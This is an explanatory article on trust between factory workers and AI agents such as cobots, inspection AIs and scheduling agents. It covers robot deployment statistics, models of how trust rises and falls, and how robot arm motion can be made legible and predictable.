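# Trustworthy AI Agents on the Factory Floor: Predictable Behaviour and Understandable Reasons

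## Trust and trustworthiness between workers and machines

Factories have used robots since the 1960s, and for most of that time the robots worked behind fences. An arm repeated one programmed motion and stopped when somebody opened the gate. More recently, manufacturers have added machines that work within reach of people, along with software that inspects parts and schedules the day's jobs. Some of these systems are *agents*, machines or programs that choose some of their own actions towards a goal. People and agents form a *human-machine team* when their tasks depend on each other, so that each must anticipate the other.

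Workers who trust an agent too much let its mistakes through, while those who trust it too little do the job twice or quietly work around the machine. An agent therefore has to deserve its co-workers' trust as well as gain it. Whether it deserves trust depends mostly on whether they can foresee what it will do and can understand and check why it did it.

### The agents on the shop floor

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the standard count of robots in its yearly *World Robotics* report. According to IFR's summary of the 2026 edition, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. They installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects 655,000 more in 2026. South Korea has 1,066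 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with a world average of 152, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026).

Many of those robots still repeat a program and make no choices. The ones that matter most for trust are collaborative robots, or *cobots*, which are industrial arms built to work near people without a fence, usually by limiting the force the arm can exert. Workers can program some of them by guiding the arm through the task by hand, and most need no extra safety measures, according to IFR's *How robots work alongside humans*. The safety claim is true at best of the arm itself, because a force limit doesn't protect workers from a hot soldering tip attached to it. Plastech, a plastics-industry news site, reports, citing IFR data, that manufacturers sold more than 64,500 cobots in 2024, nearly 12% of new installations, up from about 11,000 and 2.8% in 2017.

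The federation counts mobile robots, which carry materials between stations, as service robots rather than industrial ones. Suppliers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, 21% more than the year before, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a reprint of the federation's announcement. Warehouses and delivery firms also buy these robots, so fewer went to factories. Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots in 2025, according to the same announcement. Most photographs of humanoids on car assembly lines come from the robots' makers. The federation says that most humanoid applications remain specialised, that many need a human operator steering from a distance, and that the business case in industry is weak.

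Software agents are harder to count. An inspection AI uses camera images to score how likely each part is to be faulty. Scheduling and maintenance agents work on the plant's data. *Factory 2030 runs on more than code* (Jung, 2025) describes scheduling agents that reshuffle shifts, reassign workers and announce the changes in real time, and diagnostic agents that explain their findings to maintenance teams. Jung, who runs Bosch's industrial software business and so has a commercial interest, estimates that a single agent saves around €1 million per plant a year. Some assistants run on a *language model*, an AI model that learns from text and writes answers. As agents, they can also operate tools, for example to search the manuals or file a repair order.

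These agents differ in how much they settle without asking anyone, and so in what the person next to them has to know.

| Agent | What it decides alone | What a co-worker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cobot | Path, speed and grip, within limits an engineer set | Where the arm is going and when it will let go |
| Mobile robot | Its route, and whether to stop or go around | Which side it will pass on, and whether it has detected the person |
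| Humanoid | Balance and footing, often little else | Whether a program or a remote operator is in control right now |
| Inspection AI | The score, and so which parts fall past the cut-off | Which faults it misses and which good parts it rejects |
| Scheduling agent | The order of jobs, sometimes who does them | What changed, for what reason, and who may overrule it |
| Maintenance agent | Which readings count as a warning | What the warning rests on and how long the repair can wait |
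| Language-model assistant | The wording of an answer, and which documents or tools to use | Whether the answer comes from the plant's own records |

A worker often deals with several of these systems at once. Electronics plants are a natural setting for this, since the industry accounted for 24% of robot installations in 2024, more than any other, according to Müller's *World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). It installed another 96,400 robots in China alone in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). At one workstation in an electronics plant, for example, a cobot lifts circuit boards from a rack and hands them to an assembler, who fits the connectors by hand. Before each handover, an inspection AI scores the board's solder joints from a camera image, and if the score is bad enough, the cobot puts the board on a review tray instead.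 A scheduling agent orders the jobs, which determines the type of board that arrives next, and sometimes sends the assembler to another bench.

### What trust is, and when it fits

The usual definition of *trust* in a machine comes from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review *Trust in Automation*. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, quote it as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter. If the assembler could verify every board at a glance, she would not need to trust the inspection AI, and if a faulty board had no consequences, her trust would not matter.

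Trust is a worker's belief about an agent, and *trustworthiness* is the set of properties in the agent that justify that belief. *Building trust in the age of human-machine interaction*, an opinion paper by Chauhan, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), argues that people trust each other for qualities such as competence and sincerity, but trust a robot chiefly for how well it functions, how predictable it is and how open it is about its workings. The paper also pairs each human virtue with a machine property, such as generosity with predictability, which seems strained. The basic contrast holds up better, because workers can excuse a well-meaning colleague's bad day but can judge a cobot only by its conduct.

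Workers' trust in a machine can differ from how trustworthy it is. In an experiment by Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 42 people watched an industrial cobot's arm and guessed, as early as possible, which of six targets it was moving towards. For two of the three groups, the robot's display showed eyes or arrows pointing at the target. In the middle block of trials, the researchers made these cues point the wrong way twice. Average trust fell after the first block, which had no errors, and rose after the block with the misleading cues. This pattern was the same in all three groups, including the one that never saw a cue. Only nine participants noticed that the cues had been wrong. The researchers suspect that growing familiarity with the arm's motion caused the change. The study was small, with 14 people per group, but it suggests that a rise in trust is not good evidence that a robot has become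 more reliable.

*Reliance* is whether the worker follows, checks or overrules the agent. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An assembler who thinks an inspection AI is poor may still follow it because her tight quota leaves no time to check. Another may trust the AI but still inspect every board because the customer requires it.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the agent is in the situation at hand. Suppose 1,000 boards pass through the workstation in a shift and 20 have a fault. The inspection AI flags 18 of the 20, along with 49 of the 980 good ones. It passes the other 933 boards, of which only two are bad, so a pass is right 99.8% of the time. But 49 of the 67 flagged boards are fine, so a flag is wrong nearly three times in four. The assembler therefore needs a different level of trust for each result, and should nearly always believe a pass but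 treat a flag as a reason to check the board.

If she scraps every flagged board on the AI's word, the plant throws away 49 good boards a shift. This is *over-reliance*, following the agent when it is wrong. If the false alarms wear her down until she waves flagged boards through, up to 18 faulty boards that the AI caught reach customers. The AI's reliability can also change without anyone noticing. Suppose a new type of board arrives and the AI now catches only 8 of 20 faults, with the same 49 false alarms. It misses 12 bad boards instead of two, yet a pass is still right 98.7% of the time, so the machine seems unchanged to her. Lee and See used the term *resolution* for how finely a person's trust varies with a machine's capability.

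Too much and too little trust also cause problems in real plants. In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, a survey of 39 papers, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) found that scheduling software tends to assume people work at a constant rate all shift. Among the work they review, Thürer and colleagues showed that ignoring fatigue, especially the slump after a spell of heavy load, lowers the efficiency of the whole shop floor. A supervisor who follows such a schedule exactly trusts it too much. The survey also describes a case in which Menanno and colleagues used video of an operator to find the tasks that strained the body most and gave those tasks to cobots, which cut ergonomic stress by 13%. The study followed only one operator, so the figure is only indicative, but an assembler who trusts the cobot too little and goes back to lifting by hand loses the benefit.

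### Why a teammate differs from a tool

A torque wrench does nothing until an assembler picks it up, so she never has to wonder what it is about to do. A cobot starts actions of its own, and her next move depends on them.

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw and co-authors describe joint activity as activity in which the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. They say it rests on a usually unspoken agreement, the Basic Compact, that everyone will put effort into keeping the work coordinated and will let the others know when they can no longer do their part. The parties must be able to predict one another well enough to plan around each other, and to redirect one another when priorities change. They also need common ground, the knowledge each can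 assume the others share, and must repair it when it breaks down.

Workers need to predict a robot's actions quite specifically. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch describe this as knowing what the robot will do, when, and where. Suppose one cobot hands over a board after anything from two to six seconds, with the delays evenly spread, and another always takes five. The first is faster, averaging four seconds, but the assembler will probably get more done with the second, because she can fit a connector in a gap of known length instead of waiting with her hand out.

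The cobot has to anticipate the assembler too, if only to avoid letting go of a board before she has hold of it. Scheduling systems are far behind in anticipating workers. Pereira and colleagues found no publicly documented and validated system that feeds live estimates of a worker's state into scheduling and also takes the worker's feedback. Their survey covers published research, so a company may have such a system in house.

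Klein and his co-authors also noticed that the better an agent adapts to circumstances, the harder it may be for its partners to predict. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that agents built on language models have made this problem much worse. Earlier theories of teamwork assumed that people come to understand a partner more accurately through repeated interaction. Lou and colleagues doubt that this still holds when the partner can replan midway through a task, write fluent text with little evidence behind it, and behave differently after an update that its users never heard about. Repeated interaction may then make people's understanding of the partner less accurate.

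Their argument is theoretical, not based on an experiment, and how far it applies to a factory depends on how much freedom the agent has. A scheduling agent that can only reorder twelve approved jobs can surprise the assembler in a limited number of ways, but one that can also rewrite work instructions and message suppliers is close to what they describe. Jung says that deployments usually begin with narrow tasks such as scheduling and diagnostics, and he wants companies to connect those agents into larger systems later.

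### Doing, next, and why

An assembler at a workstation has three different questions about an agent, and a good answer to one may be useless for the others.

*Legibility* is how quickly an observer can tell an agent's goal from an action that is still under way. For example, when a robot arm starts to move, a worker may want to know whether it is bringing her a board or taking it to the review tray.

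*Predictability* is how well a co-worker can foresee what a machine will do next, ideally before it moves. An arm can be legible without being predictable. If it swings clearly towards the review tray from the start, a co-worker can tell at once where it is going, but she may still be surprised because the last 200 boards all came to her.

A *rationale* is the reason an agent gives for an action or recommendation, such as "possible cold joint, upper left corner". It matters most when an assembler has to decide whether to overrule the machine. A *black-box AI* gives an output, such as a score, without a rationale. *Explainable AI* refers to methods that show people what a model's output depended on, for example by highlighting the part of the image that raised the score. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated reason matches what actually caused the output. A reason that sounds right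 but is unfaithful can mislead the assembler. If the AI names a cold joint but in fact reacted to a reflection on the board, she will check the joint, find it sound, and not learn why the AI keeps flagging good boards.

Jung writes that the best factory agents present options, show their logic and hand over when confidence is low. This is a sensible specification, but an agent can display its reasoning and still fail to meet it if that reasoning has little to do with how the agent reached its decision.

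### Movements and decisions

Predicting a cobot's movement is also a different problem from predicting a scheduling agent's decision. A movement takes a second or two and happens in front of the assembler, so she can watch it and pull her hand back. If she misjudges it, the cobot's force limit makes the mistake less painful. She can't see the scheduling agent make a decision. She learns of it when the wrong type of board arrives or she gets a message to change benches, and by then she may have laid out connectors for a job that is no longer hers.

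Engineers can make a machine's movements predictable by fixing its path, but its decisions are harder to predict because they depend on data that changes all day, and sometimes on a model that changes too. Lou and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which steps an agent will take within a task from uncertainty about whether it still follows the same rules as last time. A worker can get used to the first kind by watching the agent, but the second can make what she has learned unreliable overnight, because a supplier may update the software between shifts.

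Changes to other AI systems can make a cobot harder to predict. Suppose the scheduling agent moves a rush order to the front on Tuesday morning, and somebody has lowered the score at which the inspection AI rejects a board. The cobot's arm follows the same paths at the same speed as on Monday, but it now brings a different type of board and goes to the review tray twice as often. The assembler, who knew Monday's movements well, can no longer tell which one is coming next.

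## How experience with a machine builds and destroys trust

The assembler who could predict the cobot's next move on Monday had learned how it behaves by working beside it. She cannot directly see whether a machine is trustworthy, so she judges it by what it does and revises her judgement as she sees more. Researchers describe a loop in which the agent acts, the worker sees the action succeed or fail, and her trust rises or falls. Her trust then influences whether she follows, checks or overrules the agent next time, which affects how much of its work she sees.

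### Trust against self-confidence

Reliance also depends on how well the worker thinks she could do the task herself. If she only half trusts an inspection AI, she will still lean on it when she thinks her own eyes are worse. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, set out the equations that Gao and Lee proposed for this in 2006. Leaving out a random term, trust after the nth use of the machine is

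T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B(n)

where B(n) is the worker's current belief about what the machine can do, and s, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far trust moves towards that belief each time. Her *self-confidence*, meaning her confidence in doing the task by hand, follows the same rule, with her belief about her own ability in place of B. She prefers the machine when trust is higher than self-confidence.

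Suppose two assemblers both rate their trust in the inspection AI at 8 out of 10, and after a bad morning both come to believe it deserves a 3. With s at 0.2, their trust falls to 7.0, 6.2 and 5.6 over the next three boards. An experienced assembler whose self-confidence stays at 6 goes back to inspecting by eye after the third board. A trainee whose self-confidence stays at 4 keeps following the AI until the eighth, although their trust was equal throughout.

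A worker can learn only from outcomes she sees. When a cobot drops a board, she sees it happen, but an inspection AI's mistakes are easier to miss. If the assembler checks every flagged board in the shift described earlier, she finds all 49 false alarms. The two faulty boards that the AI passed leave with the good ones, and she may never hear of them. She therefore learns a lot about how often the AI's flags are wrong, but almost nothing about how often it passes faulty boards.

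An operator who goes back to manual work no longer sees the machine's successes, which could restore her trust. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, describe a suggestion by Victor Riley, who studied how pilots use automation. He suggested that a pilot who can do the automated task by hand will switch the automation off quickly when it fails and switch it back on more slowly when it recovers.

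### The pasteurisation experiments

The founding experiments used computer simulations of a pasteurisation plant, which heats milk or juice to kill bacteria. Participants supervised automatic controllers and could switch to manual control at any time. In the two experiments that Muir and Moray reported in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), participants' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it. They used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they didn't. They also monitored it less as their trust grew, which is efficient while the machine works well but means that a trusted machine gets the least supervision when it develops a fault.

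Muir adapted her theory of how trust grows from a 1985 account of trust between people by Rempel and colleagues, in which trust passes through three stages. The first is *predictability*, which for Muir is the worker's impression that the machine behaves consistently. An assembler might notice that the cobot always takes five seconds. *Dependability* follows when the assembler concludes from many such observations that the cobot is a sound machine that won't let go of a board too early. *Faith* is the belief that it will also cope with situations she has not yet seen, such as a new type of board.

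Muir and Moray expected predictability to matter most at the beginning and faith at the end. Their results suggested the opposite order, according to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a study that re-examined the theory with a reprogrammed version of the plant. Researchers who later repeated the procedure found that dependability was the best predictor of trust from the start. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that nobody has said clearly how to measure the three components of trust. The stages are therefore useful names for what a worker may believe about a machine, but not a reliable guide to when each belief matters most.

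Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) offer a plausible reason why faith in a machine might come early. In *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, they argue that people with no experience of a machine commonly assume it is perfect, and that its actual performance begins to compete with this assumption once they have watched it work. With a human stranger, they say, people usually prefer to watch first and trust later. If they are right, a new cobot tends to start with more trust than it has earned, and its first visible mistake also challenges the assumption that it is perfect.

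John Lee and Neville Moray measured the changes trial by trial. Their participants ran a simulated orange-juice plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. In some trials a fault made the plant depart from what the operator had asked for. With a 30% fault, for instance, an operator who set a control to 14 might get about 10 or 18. Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising reproduce. With the products multiplied out, it is

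T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T(t) is trust in trial t. P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, which is 0 when there is no fault and ranges from 1 for an average error of 15% to 4 for an average error of 35%. Trust carries over 57% of its previous level, drops as soon as a fault appears, and rises with performance. The positive term for the previous trial's fault offsets part of the penalty for that fault already included in T(t−1).

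The table shows what the equation predicts if a plant runs steadily at 80% until a fault of the largest size cuts performance to 60%. (The performance figures are invented.)

| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault stays |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Fault appears | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| One trial later | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Two trials later | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Three trials later | 8.8 | 3.1 |

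If the fault never goes away, trust settles at about 2.7. After a brief fault, most of the lost trust returns quickly, but the rest takes several trials. Lee and Moray found that adding events from two and three trials back did not improve the fit. Older events affect current trust only through the level of trust they left behind.

Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), then connected trust with reliance. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. The bias matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, so their use of the controllers partly reflected attitudes they held before working with the machine. A further experiment showed that the model also worked under different fault conditions.

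These are strong results for a laboratory task, but the numbers are specific to that task. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the equation needs measures of faults and performance defined for the juice plant, and that it doesn't explain why the influences should simply add up. The participants were also inexperienced, according to Raeth and Reising, whereas an assembler may have worked with the same cobot for years. The structure probably still applies to factory work. Trust has some inertia, depends on faults as well as any lost output, and affects reliance only in combination with self-confidence.

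### Why one failure outweighs several successes

In Lee and Moray's equation, a 20-point rise in performance adds as much trust as a 20-point fall removes. Many researchers think falls affect trust more than rises do. Guo and Yang's 2021 model assumes this and also that trust becomes steadier with experience.

In their model, trust lies between 0 and 1 and follows a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Two numbers, a and b, fix the distribution. Each success adds a set amount to a, and each failure adds a set amount to b, usually a larger one. The predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

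trust = a / (a + b)

The starting values of a and b represent influences from before the worker used the machine, such as her general attitude to robots or what colleagues have told her. Guo and Yang estimate these values separately for each person.

In an invented example, an assembler's trust in a new cobot is a/(a + b), with a = 4 and b = 2 at the start, so her trust is 4/6, or 0.67. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 3 to b. After five good handovers her trust is 9/11, or 0.82. Then the cobot drops a board, and her trust falls to 9/14, or 0.64, which is below its starting level. She needs 14 more good handovers to regain her earlier trust of 0.82. Trust returns to its old level only when the ratio of a to b does, which takes 3a/b successes, using the values from before the failure. Here that is 27/2, or 13.5.

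After a long record of success, a failure lowers trust less, but trust takes longer to recover. After 50 straight successes, a is 54 and trust is 0.96. One dropped board then lowers her trust only to 0.92, but it takes 81 more successes to return to 0.96.

Giving failures extra weight also makes trust poorly calibrated. If a cobot consistently succeeds 90% of the time and each failure counts three times as much as a success, the assembler's trust settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75, and further experience doesn't correct it. This underestimates the cobot's reliability, though it may still be a sensible basis for behaviour if a dropped board costs three times as much as a good handover saves.

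Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment, where it predicted people's trust better than two rival models, one of them Lee and Moray's. They also list its limits, some of which matter a great deal on a factory floor. Each participant had 100 encounters with the automation in a fairly short time. The model assumes that every outcome is simply good or bad and that the person learns it at once, but people don't learn immediately about faulty boards that slip past inspection. It also assumes that the machine's ability never changes.

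Software updates break that last assumption. Suppose an update after the 50 successes makes the cobot fail half the time. After ten more boards, five of them dropped, the model's estimate of the assembler's trust is still 0.78, because the earlier successes count for so much. Under Lee and Moray's equation, only about 6% of an old level of trust remains after five trials. Both models can fit laboratory data in which the machine's basic ability is stable, but they give very different predictions of how quickly a worker would notice a change in it. Real assemblers would probably notice in fewer than ten boards, since five drops in ten are hard to ignore, but a smaller change could go unnoticed for a long time.

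The model also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite 2006 work by Madhavan and others showing that operators judge automation more harshly when it fails at an easy task than at a hard one. The assembler may forgive the inspection AI for missing a hairline crack but judge it harshly for passing a board with a missing connector.

The timing of a failure may matter too. In Guo and Yang's model, five successes and one failure lead to trust of 9/14 in any order. But Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017), in *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker*, draw on earlier research to suggest that a poor start may do more lasting harm than later failures, and that many small errors may reduce trust more than one large error. If so, a plant has good reason to test a cobot thoroughly before anyone works with it, and to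 fix small errors early.

### Faults and assurances in robot co-workers

A pasteurisation plant simulated on a screen poses no risk of collision. Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021), in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, studied a setting closer to a workstation, where 32 people worked with a virtual cobot in a mixed-reality laboratory to take apart vehicle batteries for recycling. Trust changed more while it was falling than while it was growing, as Guo and Yang's assumption would suggest.

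The researchers found that perceived reliability, predictability, dependability and faith in the cobot were all associated with the growth of trust, but none was associated with its decline. With 32 participants, the study may have been too small to detect any association with the decline. If the result holds, predictable behaviour helps a worker come to trust a cobot but does little to protect that trust once things go wrong.

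In the second phase the cobot gave spoken assurances, and the researchers varied how accurate these were and how reliably the cobot worked. Accurate feedback preserved trust when a failure was to be expected, but made no difference when the cobot worked reliably. For the assembler's workstation, this suggests that a cobot should speak before a doubtful grip and stay quiet during the hundreds of ordinary handovers, when speech would only distract. Alhaji and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a remotely operated robot that signalled how confident it was in its own sensor data. Operators divided control between themselves and the robot better, but their trust did not change. Feedback can evidently improve reliance without increasing trust, and better reliance matters more for a factory.

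Sarkar and colleagues found that a real robot's errors had no significant effect on how trustworthy, competent, likeable or human-like people found it. Participants built a toy race car under time pressure and then took it apart, with help from Baxter, a two-armed manufacturing robot. Baxter fetched the parts and showed instructions on its screen, while a hidden operator triggered each step. Depending on the condition, it made no errors, failed to pick up a component, gave wrong instructions at the start, or made both errors. Participants' personality and previous experience with robots did affect their ratings, though the effect was fairly small.

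Sarkar and colleagues conclude that workers could accept cheap, flexible robots that are not fully accurate. ​This goes further than the experiment allows.

Participants met Baxter for one short session and lost nothing when it made a mistake, so the experiment shows little about trust when something is at stake. Raeth and Reising report a related finding by Riley that danger had no effect on trust until the automation had failed twice.

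The result also contrasts with a home-care experiment at the University of Hertfordshire, which Sarkar and colleagues took as their model. Participants rated a faulty household robot as less reliable, competent and trustworthy than a working one, but more than half of them still followed its odd requests, such as pouring orange juice over a plant. A supervisor therefore can't assume that workers who complain about a cobot will also overrule it.

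### Do workers forgive a humanoid more easily?

Robot makers stand to gain from the idea that a human shape protects trust. Pereira and colleagues present it as a finding, saying that workers' trust in humanoids is more stable because workers apply to them the forgiving expectations they have of colleagues. Their survey cites a paper by Lucas and colleagues that presents a model called CalTruIAS (calibrated trust in intelligent automated systems).

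CalTruIAS extends Lee and See's work to machines that talk and behave socially. In its model, workers may trust a robot because they believe its makers meant well (benevolence), because it does the job well (competence), or because its methods make it consistent (integrity). Trust on each basis can be too high or too low independently of the others. For example, an assembler may be right that the designers wanted the cobot to avoid hitting her but overestimate its sensors' ability to prevent a collision.

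Lucas and colleagues argue that people expect perfection from machines but not from humans, so a human-like face should lower initial expectations and reduce the loss of trust after an error. The paper includes no experiment on workers and bases this claim on earlier studies, mainly by de Visser and co-workers.

In three experiments by de Visser and colleagues (2016), people took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers held up better, especially when uncertainty was greater. When the advisers also tried to repair trust as a person might, the differences in trust between them largely disappeared. This suggests that good repair behaviour can help maintain trust much as a human-like appearance does, although none of the advisers was a robot on a production line.

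A later replication weakens the case further. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, whose reliability fell in steps from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently across the advisers, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

The other main evidence comes from a 2018 experiment by Gale Lucas and a different team, in which a mechanical-looking robot made superficial errors, such as repeating itself, but gave only correct recommendations. People who had a friendly, get-to-know-you conversation with it before the task trusted it less after the errors than people who had no such conversation, apparently because the smooth chat had raised their expectations. When the conversation came after the task, it did no harm. Lucas and colleagues infer that a human look lowers expectations while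 human-like talk from a machine raises them. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it comes from comparing separate studies, and the 2018 experiment is evidence about conversation rather than looks.

Older work supports the idea that people treat human partners differently from automation. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000, *The dynamics of trust*) compared the two in a pair of simulated process-control experiments. Trust guided how people shared out tasks with either kind of partner, but the link was weaker with human partners. It is unclear whether a humanoid counts as a human partner in this sense, and the answer may vary between places. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*) found that human-like design made people see a chat system as more human, but its effects on trust differed around the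 world.

Even if workers forgave humanoids more, plants might not want them to. In the invented example above, a forgiving assembler would add 1 to b for each failure instead of 3. After five successes and a dropped board, her trust would be 0.75, and five good handovers would restore it. In the long run, her trust would also match the robot's true success rate, which is an advantage as long as that rate stays the same. But if, after 50 successes, an update made the robot fail half the time, her trust ten boards later would still be 0.89, compared with 0.78 for her less forgiving colleague.

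## Robot movements and signals that show what comes next

Trust builds up over weeks, but each handover requires a quick decision. Once the cobot has picked up a board and its arm has started to move, the assembler has a second or so to decide whether to reach for a connector or finish what she is doing. Engineers can help her by shaping the movement so that she can tell where the arm is going, or by adding a signal that shows this, such as a light or a pair of drawn eyes.

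### What makes a path predictable or legible

People who watch a partner at work expect a certain movement if they know the goal, and guess the goal if they see only the movement. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, used these two inferences to give predictability and legibility separate mathematical definitions. A path is legible if it lets an observer guess the goal quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Predictability in this sense is narrower than foreseeing what the cobot will do next, because it concerns only the path to a known goal.

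A movement that people expect does not always make its purpose clear, though roboticists had tended to assume that it would. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare the difference to handwriting in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, which extends the earlier work. People scribble in a diary however comes naturally, but they write more carefully when somebody else has to read the note.

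To plan a predictable path, the robot's software needs a model of what the observer expects. Dragan and Srinivasa took theirs from psychology, where experiments suggest that people expect others to reach their goals efficiently. They express inefficiency as a cost, C. For reaching across a table they used

C[ξ] = ½ ∫ |ξ′(t)|² dt

where ξ is a path, ξ(t) is the position of the robot's hand at time t, and ξ′(t) is its velocity. Time runs from 0 at the start of the movement to 1 at the end. Detours and bursts of speed both raise the cost, so the cheapest path is a straight line at constant speed. The predictable path from a starting point S to a goal G is then simply the cheapest one:

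predictable path = the ξ from S to G with the lowest C[ξ]

Any other path gets a predictability score of exp(−C[ξ]), which shrinks quickly as the cost rises.

Legibility takes more work, because it depends on what the observer believes partway through. When the hand has reached a point Q, the probability she gives to goal G is

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

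C[S→Q] is the cost of the movement so far. V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of moving from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost of moving from the start, S, to G. P(G) is how likely the observer thought that goal was before anything moved, and Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1 across all goals. The fraction measures how efficient the movement so far would be for a robot heading to G, so a goal becomes less likely if the hand has taken a wasteful route towards it.

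The legibility of a whole path is the probability she gives to the real goal, G*, averaged over the movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) makes early moments count for more. With f(t) = 1 − t, for instance, a correct guess counts fully at the start and not at all at the end, since by then anybody can see where the hand is.

### Two neighbouring bins

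An invented example shows how the two aims can conflict. In units of 10 cm, the cobot's gripper starts at (0, 0). The review tray is at (1, 4), 40 cm ahead and 10 cm to the right, and the handover spot is at (−1, 4), 40 cm ahead and 10 cm to the left. The arm is taking a board to the tray, but the assembler initially thinks both targets are equally likely.

With the cost above, V_G is half the squared distance to the goal. Both targets are equally far from the start, so most of the terms cancel and leave

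P(tray) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

where x is how far to the right the gripper is. Its progress forwards tells the assembler nothing, because the arm has to cover that distance whichever target it is heading for.

The straight path, x = t, has a cost of 8.5. The other path in the table, x = 4t − 3t², swings out to about 13 cm right of centre, then curves back to the tray. Its cost is 10.

| | Straight path | Path that swings right |
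|---|---|---|
| P(tray) at the start | 50% | 50% |
| P(tray) a quarter of the way through | 62% | 84% |
| P(tray) halfway | 73% | 92% |
| P(tray) three quarters of the way through | 82% | 93% |
| Legibility score, with f(t) = 1 − t | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Cost (lower is more predictable) | 8.5 | 10 |

If the movement takes two seconds and the assembler acts once she is 80% sure, she waits 1.4 seconds with the straight path and 0.4 seconds with the swinging path. But on this model, an observer who already knew the board was going to the tray would consider the straight path about four and a half times as likely as the swinging one. The arm also has to move faster to cover the longer path in the same time.

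Moving the bins further apart removes most of the conflict. With 40 cm between them, the straight path brings her to 80% after about 0.35 seconds, so exaggerating the movement would add little. Exaggeration would not help with a third bin in the middle, because the best path to it is straight and any bend would suggest one of its neighbours.

The assembler's expectations also matter. If only one board in ten goes to the tray, she starts out 90% sure that this one is coming to her. The formula then never gives the tray more than a 45% probability on the straight path, but on the swinging path the tray becomes the more likely target after about 0.8 seconds. The formula doesn't account for her seeing the arm arrive. Rare movements, which are the most likely to surprise her, therefore need the most exaggeration.

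### How far a path can bend

The legibility score does not limit how far a path can be exaggerated. In the two-bin example, the score keeps rising as the path swings further to the right, and Dragan and Srinivasa show that for this kind of layout the optimisation can make a path arbitrarily unpredictable. They therefore added a limit, C[ξ] ≤ β, so the software can exaggerate the path only until its cost reaches β.

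In an online experiment, 297 people each watched one slowed-down video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it as soon as they knew which. The seven versions ranged from the straight path to one with a limit on departure from that path (β) of 320. Legibility improved until β reached 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were more confident of the right answer at β = 40 than with either the straight path or the widest one, and the widest path made them more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. Too much exaggeration can therefore make an observer suspect a fault instead of recognising the goal.

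In a larger online experiment with 432 recruits, the researchers compared a straight path with an exaggerated one for a dot, a human arm and HERB, a two-armed mobile robot. People who saw the exaggerated path recognised the target better, scoring an average of 6.75 against 5.73 on a measure that combines speed and accuracy (random guessing would score 2.5). However, people rated the straight path as closer to what they had expected, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both effect sizes were small.

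For HERB, people expected the straight path no more than the exaggerated one. Five more people, asked how they thought HERB would reach for a bottle, gave five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. People evidently don't agree on what an efficient robot movement looks like, so no single cost function can match everyone's expectations. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest teaching the software with examples from the observer and letting people get used to the robot. In their early results, familiarity appeared to help, but only up to a point, especially when the movements looked unnatural.

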